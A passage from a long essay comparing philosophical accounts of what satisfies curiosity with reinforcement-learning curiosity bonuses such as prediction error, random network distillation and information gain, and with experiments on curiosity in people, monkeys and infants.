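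The knowledge view can accommodate this, since what the student lacks may itself be knowledge. On Pritchard's account of grasping, she lacks truths about how the lines fit together, and on Grimm's account of causes, the woman at the seaside lacks a special kind of knowledge. But the view then has to count as knowledge something that an expert can't always convey by stating it. This makes "knowledge satisfies curiosity" a more demanding claim than it seemed when Marta asked the botanist where the material came from.

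The two views could still differ in cases involving luck. Suppose the editor of Marta's botched encyclopaedia had, by luck, guessed a complete and correct account of how plants grow, and Marta studied it until everything in it made sense to her. Pritchard thinks there are good reasons to hold that a person can understand something without having the corresponding knowledge, although he sets them aside in his discussion of the tides. If he is right, Marta may understand how her plant grew without knowing it. Her curiosity would then be satisfied on the understanding view but not on Whitcomb's. I doubt that anyone's reaction to so strange a case should decide between the two views.

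In "Curiosity and Ignorance" (Croatian Journal of Philosophy, 2016), the philosopher Ilhan Inan gives a different reason why the right answer may not be enough. He claims that a person can be certain that something is true and still be ignorant of the fact that makes it true. An example from arithmetic suggests how this could happen. The smallest prime number above a trillion is odd, because every prime except two is odd. Anyone can be certain of this without knowing which number it is, and in that sense without being acquainted with the fact she is certain about.

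If Inan is right, we can be certain of something and still have plenty to be curious about. But the person in the arithmetic example doesn't seem to lack understanding, since she sees exactly why the number must be odd. She just doesn't know which number it is, and a computer could tell her. The example shows that we can be sure of a truth without knowing something closely connected with it, which is consistent with the knowledge view.

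### From curiosity to the value of understanding

Kvanvig (2013), in *Curiosity and the response-dependent special value of understanding*, connects curiosity with the value of understanding. Something has *response-dependent* value if its value comes from how certain creatures respond to it, much as a joke is funny because people are disposed to laugh at it. Miščević (2016), in *Epistemic Value. Curiosity, Knowledge and Response-Dependence*, proposes a general formula of this kind, on which a state of mind is intellectually valuable if a normally or ideally curious person would be motivated to reach it. If curious people are motivated to reach understanding, then on this formula understanding gets its value from their curiosity.

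An argument of this form relies on a claim about what curious people want, so that claim needs separate support. Some comes from cases like the tides, and some from how people describe their own curiosity. Grimm quotes the philosopher of science Carl Hempel, who wrote of a persistent desire "to know and to understand" ourselves and our world. Hempel thought this desire so strong that people without reliable knowledge often turn to myths.

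Hempel's remark about myths complicates the idea that understanding satisfies curiosity. Someone who believes that an angry god causes thunder may find that the storm, the bad harvest and her neighbour's illness all make sense together. According to the Internet Encyclopedia, Grimm calls this *subjective understanding*, a grasp of how claims fit together whether or not they are true. If curiosity aimed only at this, a good myth would satisfy it as well as good science would. Yet people withdraw their claims to understand when they discover that they were wrong. A student who gets a poor mark may say that she only thought she understood the subject, rather than that she used to understand it. Subjective understanding looks like another case of Whitcomb's hunger pill, since it removes the feeling of curiosity without providing what curiosity aims at.

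### A mature desire for truth

In his 2021 paper, Pritchard asks what an intellectually virtuous inquirer wants when she loves the truth. Offered a choice between a truth about the basic nature of the universe and the number of blades of grass on a lawn, she would choose the first, and Pritchard insists that she would do so *because* she cares about truth. Like Grimm's reader, who had no wish to count specks of dust, she isn't trying to collect as many true beliefs as possible. It also isn't clear how she would count them, since someone looking at a café sign might have one belief about it, or separate beliefs about its colour, shape and distance.

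Pritchard proposes that a mature desire for truth is a desire to understand the fundamental nature of reality. This would explain why a lover of truth would rather know the truth about the universe than the number of blades of grass. Another explanation is that she wants truths that are also important. If "important" means useful, he thinks this can't be right, because she would prefer the truth about the universe even if the number of blades of grass were more useful to know. If "important" refers to some other intellectual value, independent of truth, then we need to be told what it is, and her love of truth no longer explains her choice.

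Pritchard compares her to a mapmaker. A map that puts every garden shed in the right place but leaves out the rivers is a bad map, and a mapmaker who puts the rivers first is still aiming only at accuracy. His other example is the film *The Truman Show*, whose hero unknowingly lives on the set of a television programme. Most of Truman's everyday beliefs are true, since the producers lie to him as little as they can. But his wife and friends are actors, and counting his true beliefs wouldn't reveal that he is wrong about what kind of world he lives in.

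This seems to conflict with veritism. If only truth matters for its own sake, it is unclear why anyone would keep inquiring after finding it. The problem is pressing for Pritchard, who wants to keep veritism but argued in *Knowing the answer, understanding and epistemic value* (2008) that understanding is the proper goal of inquiry.

One of Pritchard's answers compares an inquirer to a chef. The chef's goal is to make delicious food, and she tastes it before sending it out to find out whether she has succeeded. Similarly, Pritchard says, we need knowledge or understanding to close an inquiry because they are how we tell that we have reached the truth. The comparison works quite well for knowledge but badly for understanding, as an example in Pritchard's *Understanding and veritism* (2024) shows. A recognised expert gives you an answer that makes no sense to you. You know the answer is correct,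 and Pritchard agrees that you should go on inquiring. But you aren't like the chef before she tastes, because you have already found out that you have the truth.

His other, better answer is that to understand a truth is to grasp how it fits with related truths, so a person who understands has more of the truth than a person who only knows the answer. On this account, the woman who keeps asking about the tides wants more of what she wanted before. The 2024 paper concludes that caring about truth involves wanting to understand, and that the conflict appears only in Goldman's version of veritism. Pritchard thinks the apparent conflict is one reason veritism, which nearly all epistemologists accepted a generation ago, has lost most of its supporters.

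The weak point in Pritchard's account is the word "fundamental". What counts as a basic feature on a map depends on who uses it. The London Underground map badly distorts distances, which hardly matters to a passenger but makes it useless to someone on foot. Pritchard allows that a mapmaker's purposes affect her choices, but only after the essentials are in place, and the passenger and the walker need different essentials. His list of subjects that bear on the nature of reality includes film criticism and the classification of birds. It is hard to see why these are fundamental and blades of grass trivial without appealing to what people find interesting.

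The desire Pritchard describes also differs from ordinary curiosity. People have to learn it, he says, by habit and by imitating others, whereas infants are curious without being taught. It mainly helps people judge which questions are worth asking. A physicist who longs to understand the universe may also be curious about who is moving in next door, and Pritchard's account doesn't explain what would satisfy that curiosity.

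### True answers to relevant questions

Khalifa, in *Understanding, Truth, and Epistemic Goals*, defends veritism without appealing to fundamental reality. He says the only intellectual goal science needs is true answers to relevant questions. A question can be relevant because scientists are curious about it, because it has practical uses, because answering it is part of their job, or because they have to answer it to answer another. He argues that each feature that is supposed to make understanding more valuable than truth either consists of such answers, is a means of getting them, or has no intellectual value of its own.

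Follow-up questions are central to Khalifa's account. After scientists answer a question, they ask why the answer is true and why anyone should believe it, and Khalifa says that understanding often improves as they answer more of these questions correctly. He gives a similar account of how understanding unifies a subject. Someone who sees the tides, the planets' orbits and a falling apple as instances of one law has a true answer to the question of what they have in common. The boy whose house burned down has one true answer, while his mother has many about what damaged wires do and what happens to things near them. On Khalifa's view, nothing in her understanding beyond these answers is intellectually worth having.

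But suppose the boy memorized a hundred follow-up answers. He would still be stuck on the hundred-and-first question, which his mother might be able to work out. Khalifa can count her ability as valuable because it leads to true answers. That seems right about its value, but Khalifa must then accept that she has something the boy's list doesn't contain. A curious person might want that ability for its own sake, even if a philosopher could explain its value by the answers it produces. Similarly, a hungry person wants dinner even if the value of food comes down to its nutrients.

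Khalifa doesn't need to deny this. He says he is offering no positive argument for veritism, only resisting the claim that understanding refutes it, and he accepts that scientists can have other goals. His argument removes a reason for thinking that science must value understanding over truth, but it doesn't settle whether the woman by the sea wanted understanding.

### Understanding that rests on falsehoods

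Catherine Elgin thinks that the link between understanding and truth is much looser. Scientists often explain things with *idealisations*, assumptions that they know to be false. The ideal gas law, for instance, relates the pressure p of a gas to the volume V<sub>m</sub> taken up by a fixed quantity of it and to its temperature T:

pV<sub>m</sub> = RT

where R is a constant. Some derivations of the law assume that the particles of the gas never interact. Real particles do, but students who work through such a derivation come away understanding gases better. If understanding satisfies curiosity, and falsehoods like this can be central to understanding, then perhaps curiosity doesn't aim at truth at all.

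Pritchard replies, as the Internet Encyclopedia reports, that a scientist can *accept* the ideal gas law for the purposes of her reasoning without *believing* that any gas fits it exactly. Elgin grants this. In fact, a scientist who took the law to be literally true would understand gases less well than her colleagues. Khalifa replies that the assumption that gas particles don't interact is a false answer to an irrelevant question. Anyone deriving the law wants to know why it holds at low pressure and high temperature, and whether the particles interact is not part of the answer. The assumption is useful because it makes the consequences of the true part of the theory easier to see.

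These replies deal well with falsehoods that scientists adopt knowingly, but Elgin also gives examples of falsehoods that people sincerely believe. Copernicus held that the Earth travels round the Sun in a circle, which Kepler corrected to an ellipse. A seven-year-old may think that humans descended from apes, when humans and the other great apes share an ancestor that was not strictly an ape. Copernicus and the child each seem to understand something despite their false beliefs.

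I think they do, but I think we credit them with understanding because of what they got right. The Earth's orbit is very nearly a circle, and humans are closely related to apes. Khalifa points out that "approximately, p" can be true when p is false, and the approximate version of each belief is true. If Copernicus had been as wrong about the motion of the Earth as he was about the exact shape of its orbit, nobody would use him as an example of understanding. But requiring every belief to be true would be absurd, since an expert would then lose her understanding of a subject by making one trivial mistake. In *Veritism and the Goal of Inquiry*, Pritchard similarly argues against Elgin that understanding a subject can be central to inquiry while truth remains the fundamental good.

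Elgin's examples show that understanding comes in degrees, which is easy to miss on the knowledge view. Kepler understood the planets better than Copernicus did, and present-day astronomers understand them better than Kepler did. If curiosity about a subject aims at understanding it, that curiosity can be partly satisfied, but perhaps never completely.

### Football scores, zebras and pluralism

A football fan who missed last night's match wonders what the score was, and stops wondering when a friend tells her it was 2–1. There was nothing for her to grasp except the score. Telephone numbers are similar, since their digits don't depend on one another in any way she could understand. (Most people who want a telephone number want to ring it, so by Haziza's definition they aren't curious, but someone who idly wonders whether an old friend has kept the same number is.) Many fans do want to understand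 how the match went, but one who only wants the score is still curious, and she gets what she wants. Understanding therefore can't be the *unique* satisfier of curiosity in Whitcomb's sense.

In 2016 Pritchard makes a similar concession about inquiry, retreating from his 2008 claim. His example is a police constable who has to find out whether the animal in a zoo's zebra enclosure is a zebra or a disguised mule. The word of a reliable, independent informant will usually be enough, because nobody has asked her to explain anything. He concludes that only knowledge properly closes an inquiry, but that inquiries into why something is so require the special kind of knowledge that understanding involves. He calls this the *complex knowledge account*. Applied to curiosity, it is a form of *pluralism*, the view that what satisfies curiosity varies with the question. A bolder pluralist could add that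 true belief is enough for some questions, but the lottery player had a plain question of fact and stayed curious when he had only the odds.

Pluralists need a way to tell what would satisfy curiosity about a given question. The wording is one clue, since people who ask "who" or "whether" seem to want an answer, while people who ask "why" or "how" seem to want understanding. Even a short answer to a "why" question can complete someone's understanding if they already know the rest. A fan who asks why the referee stopped the match is content to hear that a dog ran onto the pitch, because she already knows what happens when one does. Like the mother whose house burned down, she needs only the cause, whereas the boy needs much more.

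Without some such rule, pluralism is too easy to defend. If a person keeps wondering after she knows the answer, a pluralist can say that her question required understanding, and if she stops, that it didn't. Whitcomb's claim that one state satisfies every curious person is easier to test, because a counterexample would refute it.

Pluralism also weakens the argument that understanding is specially valuable because curious people want it. On that argument, understanding is special only where they want it. The fan who knows the score has no reason from her curiosity to think that understanding would have been better.

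## What a curiosity bonus rewards

Suppose the greenhouse agent moves a pot into the shade. Its world model forecasts the next readings, and a program calculates how far the forecast was from the actual readings. The training software uses this error twice. It passes the error to the policy as reward, which makes the agent more likely to shade pots in future. It also uses the error as the world model's loss, and adjusts the model so that its next forecast for a shaded pot will be closer.

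Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, built an agent that works like this. Forecasting every pixel of a camera image is very hard, so a neural network first turns each image into a list of 288 numbers, called *features*, and the world model forecasts those. If z stands for the features of the next image and ẑ for the forecast, the agent's reward is

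r = (η/2) ‖ẑ − z‖²

The double bars denote the distance between the two lists, and η is a positive number that scales the reward. The world model's loss is ½‖ẑ − z‖², so the reward is η times the loss.

Pathak and colleagues write the whole training problem as one quantity to minimise. In words, it is

−λ × (expected total reward) + (1 − β) × (loss of the feature network) + β × (loss of the world model)

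where λ and β are weights. The world model's error occurs in this expression twice, once with a plus sign, as loss, and once with a minus sign, inside the reward. The two don't cancel out, because the software changes different parts of the agent for each. It adjusts the world model to make the error smaller and the policy to make it larger.

The world model's training therefore aims at lower prediction loss, but the policy's reward drops when that loss falls. Engineers still get a better model as long as large errors mark places where the model can learn, because the policy then takes the agent to useful data. If the error somewhere stays large whatever the model learns, however, the policy can maximize its reward by keeping the agent there.

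### Four formulas

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, give the prediction-error bonus a more general form. Their world model assigns a probability p to each possible outcome, and the reward is

r = −ln p(what happened)

This quantity is the *surprisal* of the outcome. It is zero for an outcome to which the model assigned probability 1, and it grows as that probability falls. If the model's forecast is a bell curve of fixed width, surprisal is the same as squared error apart from constants, so the two formulas reward the same things.

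*Random network distillation* uses no world model at all. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, take a neural network f with random settings and never train it. They then train another network, f̂, to reproduce its output for whatever the agent is currently observing, x. The reward is the remaining discrepancy:

r = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

Neural networks make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data, so the discrepancy between the trained network's output and f's is large for unfamiliar observations and shrinks as they become familiar. The randomness of a coin toss doesn't keep the discrepancy high, because the trained network only has to match f's output for the side that came up. But it learns nothing about what will happen next, because even with zero loss it would only reproduce f's outputs, which describe nothing in particular.

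A *learning-progress bonus* rewards improvement. If e<sub>before</sub> is the world model's error on an outcome and e<sub>after</sub> is its error on the same outcome once it has trained on it, the reward is

r = e<sub>before</sub> − e<sub>after</sub>

This bonus does reward the policy when the loss falls. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed both this bonus and the prediction-error bonus in 1991, according to *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026). The bonus for improvement was slower to catch on in large systems. In 2017 Pathak and colleagues wrote that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to measure learning progress.

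*Information gain* requires a model that spreads its confidence over several hypotheses. Let p(h) be the probability it gives to hypothesis h before an observation o, and p(h | o) the probability afterwards. The reward is

r = Σ<sub>h</sub> p(h | o) ln [ p(h | o) / p(h) ]

with one term in the sum for each hypothesis. The result is zero if the observation leaves every probability where it was, and large if it moves confidence onto a hypothesis that looked unlikely.

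Surprisal and information gain are both called "surprise". Surprisal measures how improbable an outcome was, while information gain (or "Bayesian surprise") measures how much the outcome changed the model's beliefs. Schmidhuber's example of a television showing static illustrates the difference. Each frame is one of a vast number that could have appeared, so its surprisal is very high, but it teaches the viewer nothing about the television. Nagel calls the static information-rich but *unsurprising*, because we have no expectations for the next frame to violate. That is a reasonable use of the word, but surprisal measures something else, so an agent rewarded for surprisal doesn't have the appetite for surprise that she describes in animals.

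### A lever, a coin and a screen

A small calculation shows how far the bonuses differ for an agent with three devices. Pulling a lever always lights a lamp. A bent coin lands heads 70% of the time. A screen shows a 0 or a 1 with equal probability, and nothing the agent can observe helps predict which. At the start, the agent's world model gives both outcomes of each device a probability of 50%.

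The loss on a forecast is its surprisal. The model starts at 50% for every device, so its initial loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.693. After long practice it is 99% sure that the lever will light the lamp, and its loss there is −ln 0.99, about 0.010. Its best forecast for the coin is 70% heads, which gives a loss of 0.357 on each head and 1.204 on each tail, an average of 0.611. It can't improve on 50% for the screen, so that loss stays at 0.693. The remaining losses on the coin and the screen are irreducible noise.

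| | Lever | Coin | Screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss at the start | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Average loss after learning | 0.010 | 0.611 | 0.693 |
| Total fall in average loss | 0.683 | 0.082 | 0 |
| Information gain from the first try | 0.693 | 0.082 | 0 |

With a prediction-error bonus, the agent at first has no reason to prefer any device. As the model learns, the reward at the lever disappears and the reward at the coin falls a little, so the screen becomes the most rewarding device and remains so indefinitely. The coin is nearly as good. Each tail brings the agent a reward of 1.204, more than it ever gets from the screen, even long after the model has learned the coin's bias and another tail changes nothing.

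If the bonus rewards a fall in the model's average loss, the agent goes to the lever, then to the coin, and never to the screen. Once the model has learned all it can, none of the devices gives any reward.

Information gain depends on the hypotheses the model starts with. Suppose it has only two hypotheses about the lever, that it always lights the lamp and that it never does, and they are equally likely. One pull shows which is true, a gain of ln 2, or 0.693. Suppose it also has two equally likely hypotheses about the coin, that it lands heads 70% of the time and that it lands tails 70% of the time. One toss moves their probabilities from 50–50 to 70–30, a gain of 0.082. If its only hypothesis about the screen is that it is fair, watching the screen yields no gain.

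So far this agrees with learning progress, but the two bonuses later differ. After many tosses the model becomes practically certain which side the coin favours, and by then its total information gain from the coin is, on average, close to 0.693, as much as it got from the lever. It has learned just as much about which hypothesis is true, but this improves its forecasts far less. The bonuses also differ at the screen if the model begins unsure whether the screen is fair. Watching it for an hour would then yield information, although the forecast would start and end at 50% and the loss would still be 0.693. A person who wondered whether the screen was random would say she had found out, but an agent rewarded only for falling loss would get nothing for the same discovery.

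With random network distillation, the agent gets very little bonus from any of these devices once it has seen the lamp lit, both sides of the coin and both digits many times. It ignores the screen, as an engineer would want, but only because the digits have become familiar. It would also ignore a device that showed familiar digits in a complicated pattern the model had not yet learned.

### Measuring progress on noise

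The learning-progress formula can reward the agent for a change that doesn't improve the model's forecasts. The table doesn't show this because it uses average losses. Suppose the screen shows a 1 and the model responds by raising its forecast for a 1 from 50% to 51%. Its loss *on that same digit* falls from 0.693 to 0.673, so the agent gets a reward of 0.020. But the screen is still fair, so the model's average loss on future digits has gone up very slightly. If a 0 comes next, the model moves its forecast back and the agent gets another reward.

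With updates of the same size, the one-step formula's reward at this screen stays at about 0.02 per digit, while its reward at the lever starts at 0.02 and shrinks as the model learns. This case contradicts Bhaskara and Wang's claim that the formula yields less on average for noise than for things the model can learn. A programmer can avoid rewarding noise this way by measuring the loss on outcomes the model hasn't just trained on, or by comparing averages over long stretches of time.

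Bhaskara and Wang make the related objection that a single outcome is a noisy guide to how much error will remain. They train an additional network, the *critic*, to estimate the error that will be left at each place once the world model has learned all it can, and they reward the agent for the current error minus this estimate. If the estimate is accurate, the reward is zero at the screen from the start, and at the coin it starts at 0.082. The prediction-error bonus is the special case that assumes no error will be left anywhere. Bhaskara and Wang also show that, if future rewards count as much as present ones, these rewards add up to the total improvement in the model's predictions for everything the agent has visited. In a simple grid world that mixed learnable and random events, their agent learned faster and ended up with a more accurate world model than agents rewarded for prediction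 error, for visiting rare places or by random network distillation. They kept the grid world small on purpose, so the result is weak evidence about richer settings.

### The experiments of 2017 and 2018

Pathak and colleagues had a different remedy for noise. They imagined an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. It would never learn to predict each leaf's position, so a bonus for errors in predicting pixels would keep it watching, even though the leaves didn't affect it. They therefore trained their feature network to infer the agent's action from the images before and after it. Leaves don't help with this task, so training doesn't push the network to include them in the features. If the features omit the leaves, the world model doesn't have to predict them and makes no errors about them.

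The agent had to find a vest in a nine-room maze from the video game *Doom*. It received a reward of 1 only for finding the vest, and each attempt lasted at most 2,100 steps. Starting 270 steps away by the shortest route, an agent without a bonus never learned to find the vest, while the agent with the bonus learned to find it every time. From 350 steps away, the agent with the bonus achieved a perfect score in 66% of its runs, and a version that forecast pixels never succeeded. Each algorithm was run only three times. When static covered 40% of the image in the 270-step task, the agent with the bonus still achieved a perfect score, and the pixel version did much worse.

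Pathak and colleagues also trained an agent on *Super Mario Bros.* with the bonus as its only reward. It got through more than 30% of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies. They suggest it learned this because dying kept it in parts of the game it could already predict. It got stuck at a pit that takes 15 to 20 correct key presses to cross.

In a large-scale study, Burda, Pathak and colleagues removed the games' own rewards from 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. They also removed the signal that a game had ended, because an agent can learn to survive from that signal alone. The agent outscored a randomly acting one in 75% of the Atari games with the action-based features, and in 70% with features from an untrained random network. In some games it did worse than random. The researchers think curiosity often raised the score because designers make games in which looking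 for novelty also leads to progress. In *Breakout*, for example, the pattern of remaining bricks becomes more complicated the longer the agent keeps hitting them.

They then tested the thought experiment about the television. In another nine-room maze, an agent rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it, while an agent that also had the bonus usually learned to reach it every time. When they added a television and an action that changed its channel at random, learning slowed drastically, though some agents still learned to reach the goal if the experiment ran long enough. The action-based features didn't help, because the agent itself was now causing the noise. Burda and colleagues explain that even with a perfect world model, the average reward for a random event equals its *entropy*, which is 0.693 for the screen and 0.611 for the coin. They add that the bonus can also persist without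 true randomness, if the model is too simple for its environment or can't observe everything that matters.

The researchers hadn't noticed the problem in their ordinary games, but the random network distillation study found it in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which rewards are very far apart. The game's software sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, and an agent with a prediction-error bonus ended up going back and forth between two rooms. Near a doorway, the random repeats made it impossible to predict which room the agent would be in next, so its prediction error never went away. Similar behaviour appeared in two other Atari games, *Pitfall!* and *Private Eye*. In *Montezuma's Revenge* the agent finished with an average score of 400, compared with 2,497 for an agent with no bonus, 4,753 for an average human and 8,152 for the agent with random network distillation.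 Once that last agent had collected the points it could reliably get, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull, perhaps because such dangerous moments were rare in its past experience.

These experiments show that the bonuses make agents explore. They are weaker evidence that the bonuses produce better world models, because the researchers mostly counted points, rooms and levels. Those counts don't measure how good a model is, since an agent can cross a level with a poor model or have an excellent model of a room it never leaves. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier work for measuring how much of an environment an agent covers or how well its policy adapts. It proposes that the main function of such rewards is to build world models that help an agent take on new tasks with little further experience.

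### Bonuses in 2025 and 2026

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) still calls finding a bonus that ignores noise an open problem. It proposes rewarding learning progress, since noise that no agent can learn to predict produces none. *What You Think is What You See* (2026) applies curiosity to agents built on models that handle both images and text, and has them explore in ways that test and correct their picture of the environment.

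Engineers have also carried the idea over to language models. In one common kind of training, a language model answers mathematics problems many times over, a program checks the final answers, and training makes correct responses more likely. The model tends to settle on a few ways of answering too early. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, counter this by adding a bonus for responses that the model itself found improbable. If a response consists of T words or pieces of words, called tokens, the bonus is

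B = −(1/T) Σ<sub>t</sub> ln π(token t | the question and the earlier tokens)

where π is the probability the model gave to each token as it wrote. They cap the bonus at a fraction of the reward for correctness, so that a strange wrong answer still counts as wrong, and they reduce it as training goes on. Among correct answers, the unusual ones then get the most encouragement, and among wrong answers the confident ones get the heaviest penalty. Dai and colleagues report a gain of about three points on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition.

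This formula has the same form as the surprisal bonus but measures something different. The greenhouse agent's surprisal depends on the scales' readings. The language model both writes the text and supplies the probabilities, so a high bonus shows only that it wrote something it seldom writes, not that it failed to predict anything outside the text. Like the surprisal bonus, this one fades with repetition, because rewarding an unusual answer makes the model more likely to give it again.

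*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) uses the model's internal representations to encourage variety. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) includes an optional bonus of this type. The bonus is higher for a response whose internal representation differs from those of other responses to the same prompt, but it has a weight of only 0.1. Here too, the bonus rewards variety in what the agent produces.

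Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that such systems shouldn't be called curious. Schmidhuber, a co-author, founded the tradition that the paper partly defends. They would reserve the term for a system that predicts how its environment will respond to its actions, improves those predictions from what it observes, chooses actions because it expects to learn from them, and keeps the improvement afterwards. By this standard, a language model that produces more varied text is only sampling more widely from what it already has. The criticism applies to Dai and colleagues' bonus for improbable text, but less to their bonus for disagreement among several estimates of how well an answer will score, because those estimates predict what a separate checker will decide.

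Amayuelas and colleagues largely accept the objection that a language model improves its predictions while it works, since it takes account of everything it has seen so far in the session. They reply that the model doesn't choose its actions to improve those predictions, and that the improvement disappears when the session's text grows longer than the model can read at once.

Amayuelas and colleagues also describe systems that come closer to their standard. WorldLLM keeps a set of hypotheses about its environment, written in ordinary language, and revises them as results come in. It did best with a reward for prediction error, and did worse with one for learning progress because progress was hard to estimate. SENSEI trains a world model and explores where that model is uncertain for lack of experience. AutoDiscovery asks a language model how strongly it believes a hypothesis before and after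 an experiment on real data, and uses the change in belief as a reward to guide its search for further hypotheses. Amayuelas and colleagues allow a system to measure expected improvement by prediction error, information gain or learning progress. Including prediction error is generous, because an agent rewarded for it gets its highest lasting reward at the random screen, where it improves nothing.

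### Reward for the answer and reward for the error

A curious person wants an answer and is pleased to get it. Peter Carruthers argues, in a passage Nagel discusses, that this pleasure is how creatures get better at satisfying their curiosity, because it makes them more likely to repeat whatever they did to learn the answer. A prediction-error bonus looks similar, because the agent often gets its reward at the moment it learns something. When it first pulls the lever, its model learns what the lever does from the same observation that produces the error.

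The difference shows when learning takes time. Suppose the world model's loss at the lever falls in equal steps from 0.693 to 0.010. If this takes ten pulls, the prediction errors add up to about 3.5. If it takes a hundred, they add up to about 35, so the agent gets ten times as much reward for learning ten times more slowly. The total fall in loss is 0.683 either way. Marta would not ordinarily be more satisfied if the botanist took ten visits to explain his answer, though she might enjoy the visits, as people enjoy a detective story that keeps them guessing. In this respect, rewards for learning progress and information gain are closer to human curiosity, especially if Haziza is right that curiosity is a desire to *come to* know.

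Curiosity and the bonus also fade for different reasons. Marta stops wondering about her sunflower because she has what she wanted, whereas an agent with a prediction-error bonus leaves the lever because it no longer gets any reward there. Pathak and colleagues saw what can happen when the reward runs out everywhere the agent can reach. A policy trained on the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* covered an average distance of 319 when they tried it on the third. They then trained it further on the third level with the bonus alone. It kept reaching a point it couldn't pass, in surroundings it could already predict, and with almost no reward to guide the training, its average distance fell to 97.5.

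## What human and animal curiosity responds to

An agent rewarded for its prediction errors will keep watching a screen of random static. Most people soon get bored with static, which suggests that their curiosity responds to something closer to learning. But people also open other people's envelopes and watch dice roll, even though this teaches them nothing about the next envelope or roll. Psychologists have found both tendencies in humans and other animals.

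### Paying for useless answers

Hsee and Ruan, in *The Pandora Effect* (2016), tested whether people would accept pain to settle a trivial question. In one experiment, which Nagel describes, participants thought they were waiting for another study to start. They spent four minutes alone with thirty pens, which they could click to kill time. Ten had red stickers and always gave a mildly painful electric shock, ten had green stickers and never did, and ten had yellow stickers and might do either. On average, participants clicked 4.16 yellow pens, 1.69 green ones and 1.03 red ones. The number of yellow pens clicked varied a great deal (the standard deviation was 3.67), so quite a few participants must have clicked almost none.

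In another experiment, described in Scientific American's *Curiosity Is Not Intrinsically Good*, 27 students knew which pens gave shocks and another 27 knew only that some did. The second group clicked more pens and got more shocks. Later experiments found the same effect with the sound of fingernails on a chalkboard and with photographs of repulsive insects.

As Nagel points out, boredom doesn't explain the preference for yellow very well, because anyone who wanted variety could have alternated between red and green. Hsee and Ruan conclude that people have an inherent desire to resolve uncertainty, even when they expect to suffer for it.

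Clicking a yellow pen shows whether *that* pen is live, but even someone who clicked all ten couldn't predict an eleventh very well. So the clickers weren't mainly improving a general model of yellow pens. An information-gain bonus calculated separately for each pen would reward their clicks, whereas a bonus for better forecasts about yellow pens in general would soon run out. Yet Nagel also points out that curious people aren't constantly tempted to flip coins, although each toss settles something too. One difference is that the battery was already live or dead before anyone clicked, while the result of a coin toss doesn't exist until the coin is tossed.

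The clickers did not enjoy themselves. Chicago Booth's *Why Curiosity Gets the Better of Us* reports that people who faced uncertainty and acted to resolve it felt worse overall than people who knew what to expect. When the researchers asked participants to predict how they would feel about a choice before making it, they clicked fewer pens and felt happier, according to Medical Xpress (2016). This is the reverse of Whitcomb's hunger pill, since the clicker has her answer and feels worse. (The shocks presumably account for much of her mood, so she may still have been glad to find out.)

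People will also take risks for an explanation. Nagel describes a study in which Lau and colleagues asked people trivia questions or showed them short videos of magic tricks. Participants would risk an electric shock for a chance to learn the answer or how the trick was done, and the more curious they were, the more risk they accepted. A person who wonders how a trick works wants more than a name or a date, so the result fits the view that some curiosity aims at understanding. But it doesn't show that knowing the secret without understanding it would leave viewers curious. To test that, an experimenter would have to tell some viewers the secret in terms they couldn't follow and see whether they stayed curious.

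Monkeys also give up rewards for information they can't immediately use. In *Monkeys are curious about counterfactual outcomes*, Wang and Hayden (2019) call an animal curious if it gives up a reward for information, the information has no immediate use, and the animal gives up more when more information is on offer. They report that macaques met all three conditions. The monkeys gave up some juice to see what they would have won if they had chosen differently. They gave up more when that outcome had higher entropy, which for a gamble with two outcomes means that the odds were closer to 50–50.

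In most experiments before Wang and Hayden's, the information was about a reward still to come. *To know or not to know?* (Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies in which an animal chooses between two options. One shows straight away whether food is coming, and the other leaves the animal uncertain until the food does or doesn't arrive. The animal can't use the information to change the outcome. Pigeons and starlings prefer the informative option even when it yields only a fifth as much food. They may want to reduce their uncertainty, or they may just like seeing a light they associate with food. Wang and Hayden tested monkeys' curiosity about rewards they had already missed in order to rule out this second, simpler explanation.

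The evidence for this "good news" explanation is strongest in pigeons, which don't seem to seek out signals that clearly indicate only bad outcomes. Rats, however, prefer the informative option even without a conspicuous signal for food. Monkeys may have both motives. In *Intrinsically motivated oculomotor exploration guided by uncertainty reduction and conditioned reinforcement in non-human primates* (2016), monkeys took an interest in a second cue even when the first had already shown whether a reward was coming. Their licking showed that they had taken in the first cue, so the second gave them no new information.

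Wang and Hayden's result is harder to explain as a taste for good news. If the monkeys simply liked seeing signs of juice, they should have given up the most to see a large prize they were sure they had missed, but they gave up the most when they were least sure what they had missed. Children look back at missed outcomes too. *Counterfactual curiosity* describes a card game in which four- and five-year-olds could use "X-ray glasses" to see the card they hadn't picked. Three-quarters of them looked at least sometimes, whether or not they could replay the round. They looked more often after a bad result, so something like regret may have motivated them as well as uncertainty.

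Taken alone, the monkeys' choices look like those of an agent rewarded for surprisal, because the average surprisal of an outcome is its entropy. If the monkeys already knew the odds, seeing how a rejected gamble turned out could not have improved their forecast of the next one.

### Moderate uncertainty

In a study by Kang and colleagues that Nagel describes, most people's curiosity about the answers to trivia questions peaked when they were moderately confident of being right. People were less curious when they were very confident or had almost no confidence, so curiosity doesn't simply grow with uncertainty.

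The interpretation of this result depends on whether we mean uncertainty about the answer or uncertainty about one's own guess. Someone who is 50% confident in her guess is as unsure as she can be about whether it is right. Someone with no idea is more uncertain about the answer, because many answers seem possible, but she can be almost sure that her guess is wrong. If curiosity grew with uncertainty about the answer, the second person should be more curious, but in Kang's study people like her were less curious. If curiosity grows with uncertainty about one's own guess, a simple preference for uncertainty predicts the result. Nagel mentions the usual explanation, that people can learn most from questions between what they already know and what they can't yet grasp. Kang's study is consistent with that explanation but doesn't require it.

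Infants provide better evidence against a simple appetite for surprise. Kidd and colleagues measured how predictable each event was, given what the infant had already seen. The infants tended to look away when events were too predictable or too unpredictable. A surprisal bonus would have kept them watching the most unpredictable events.

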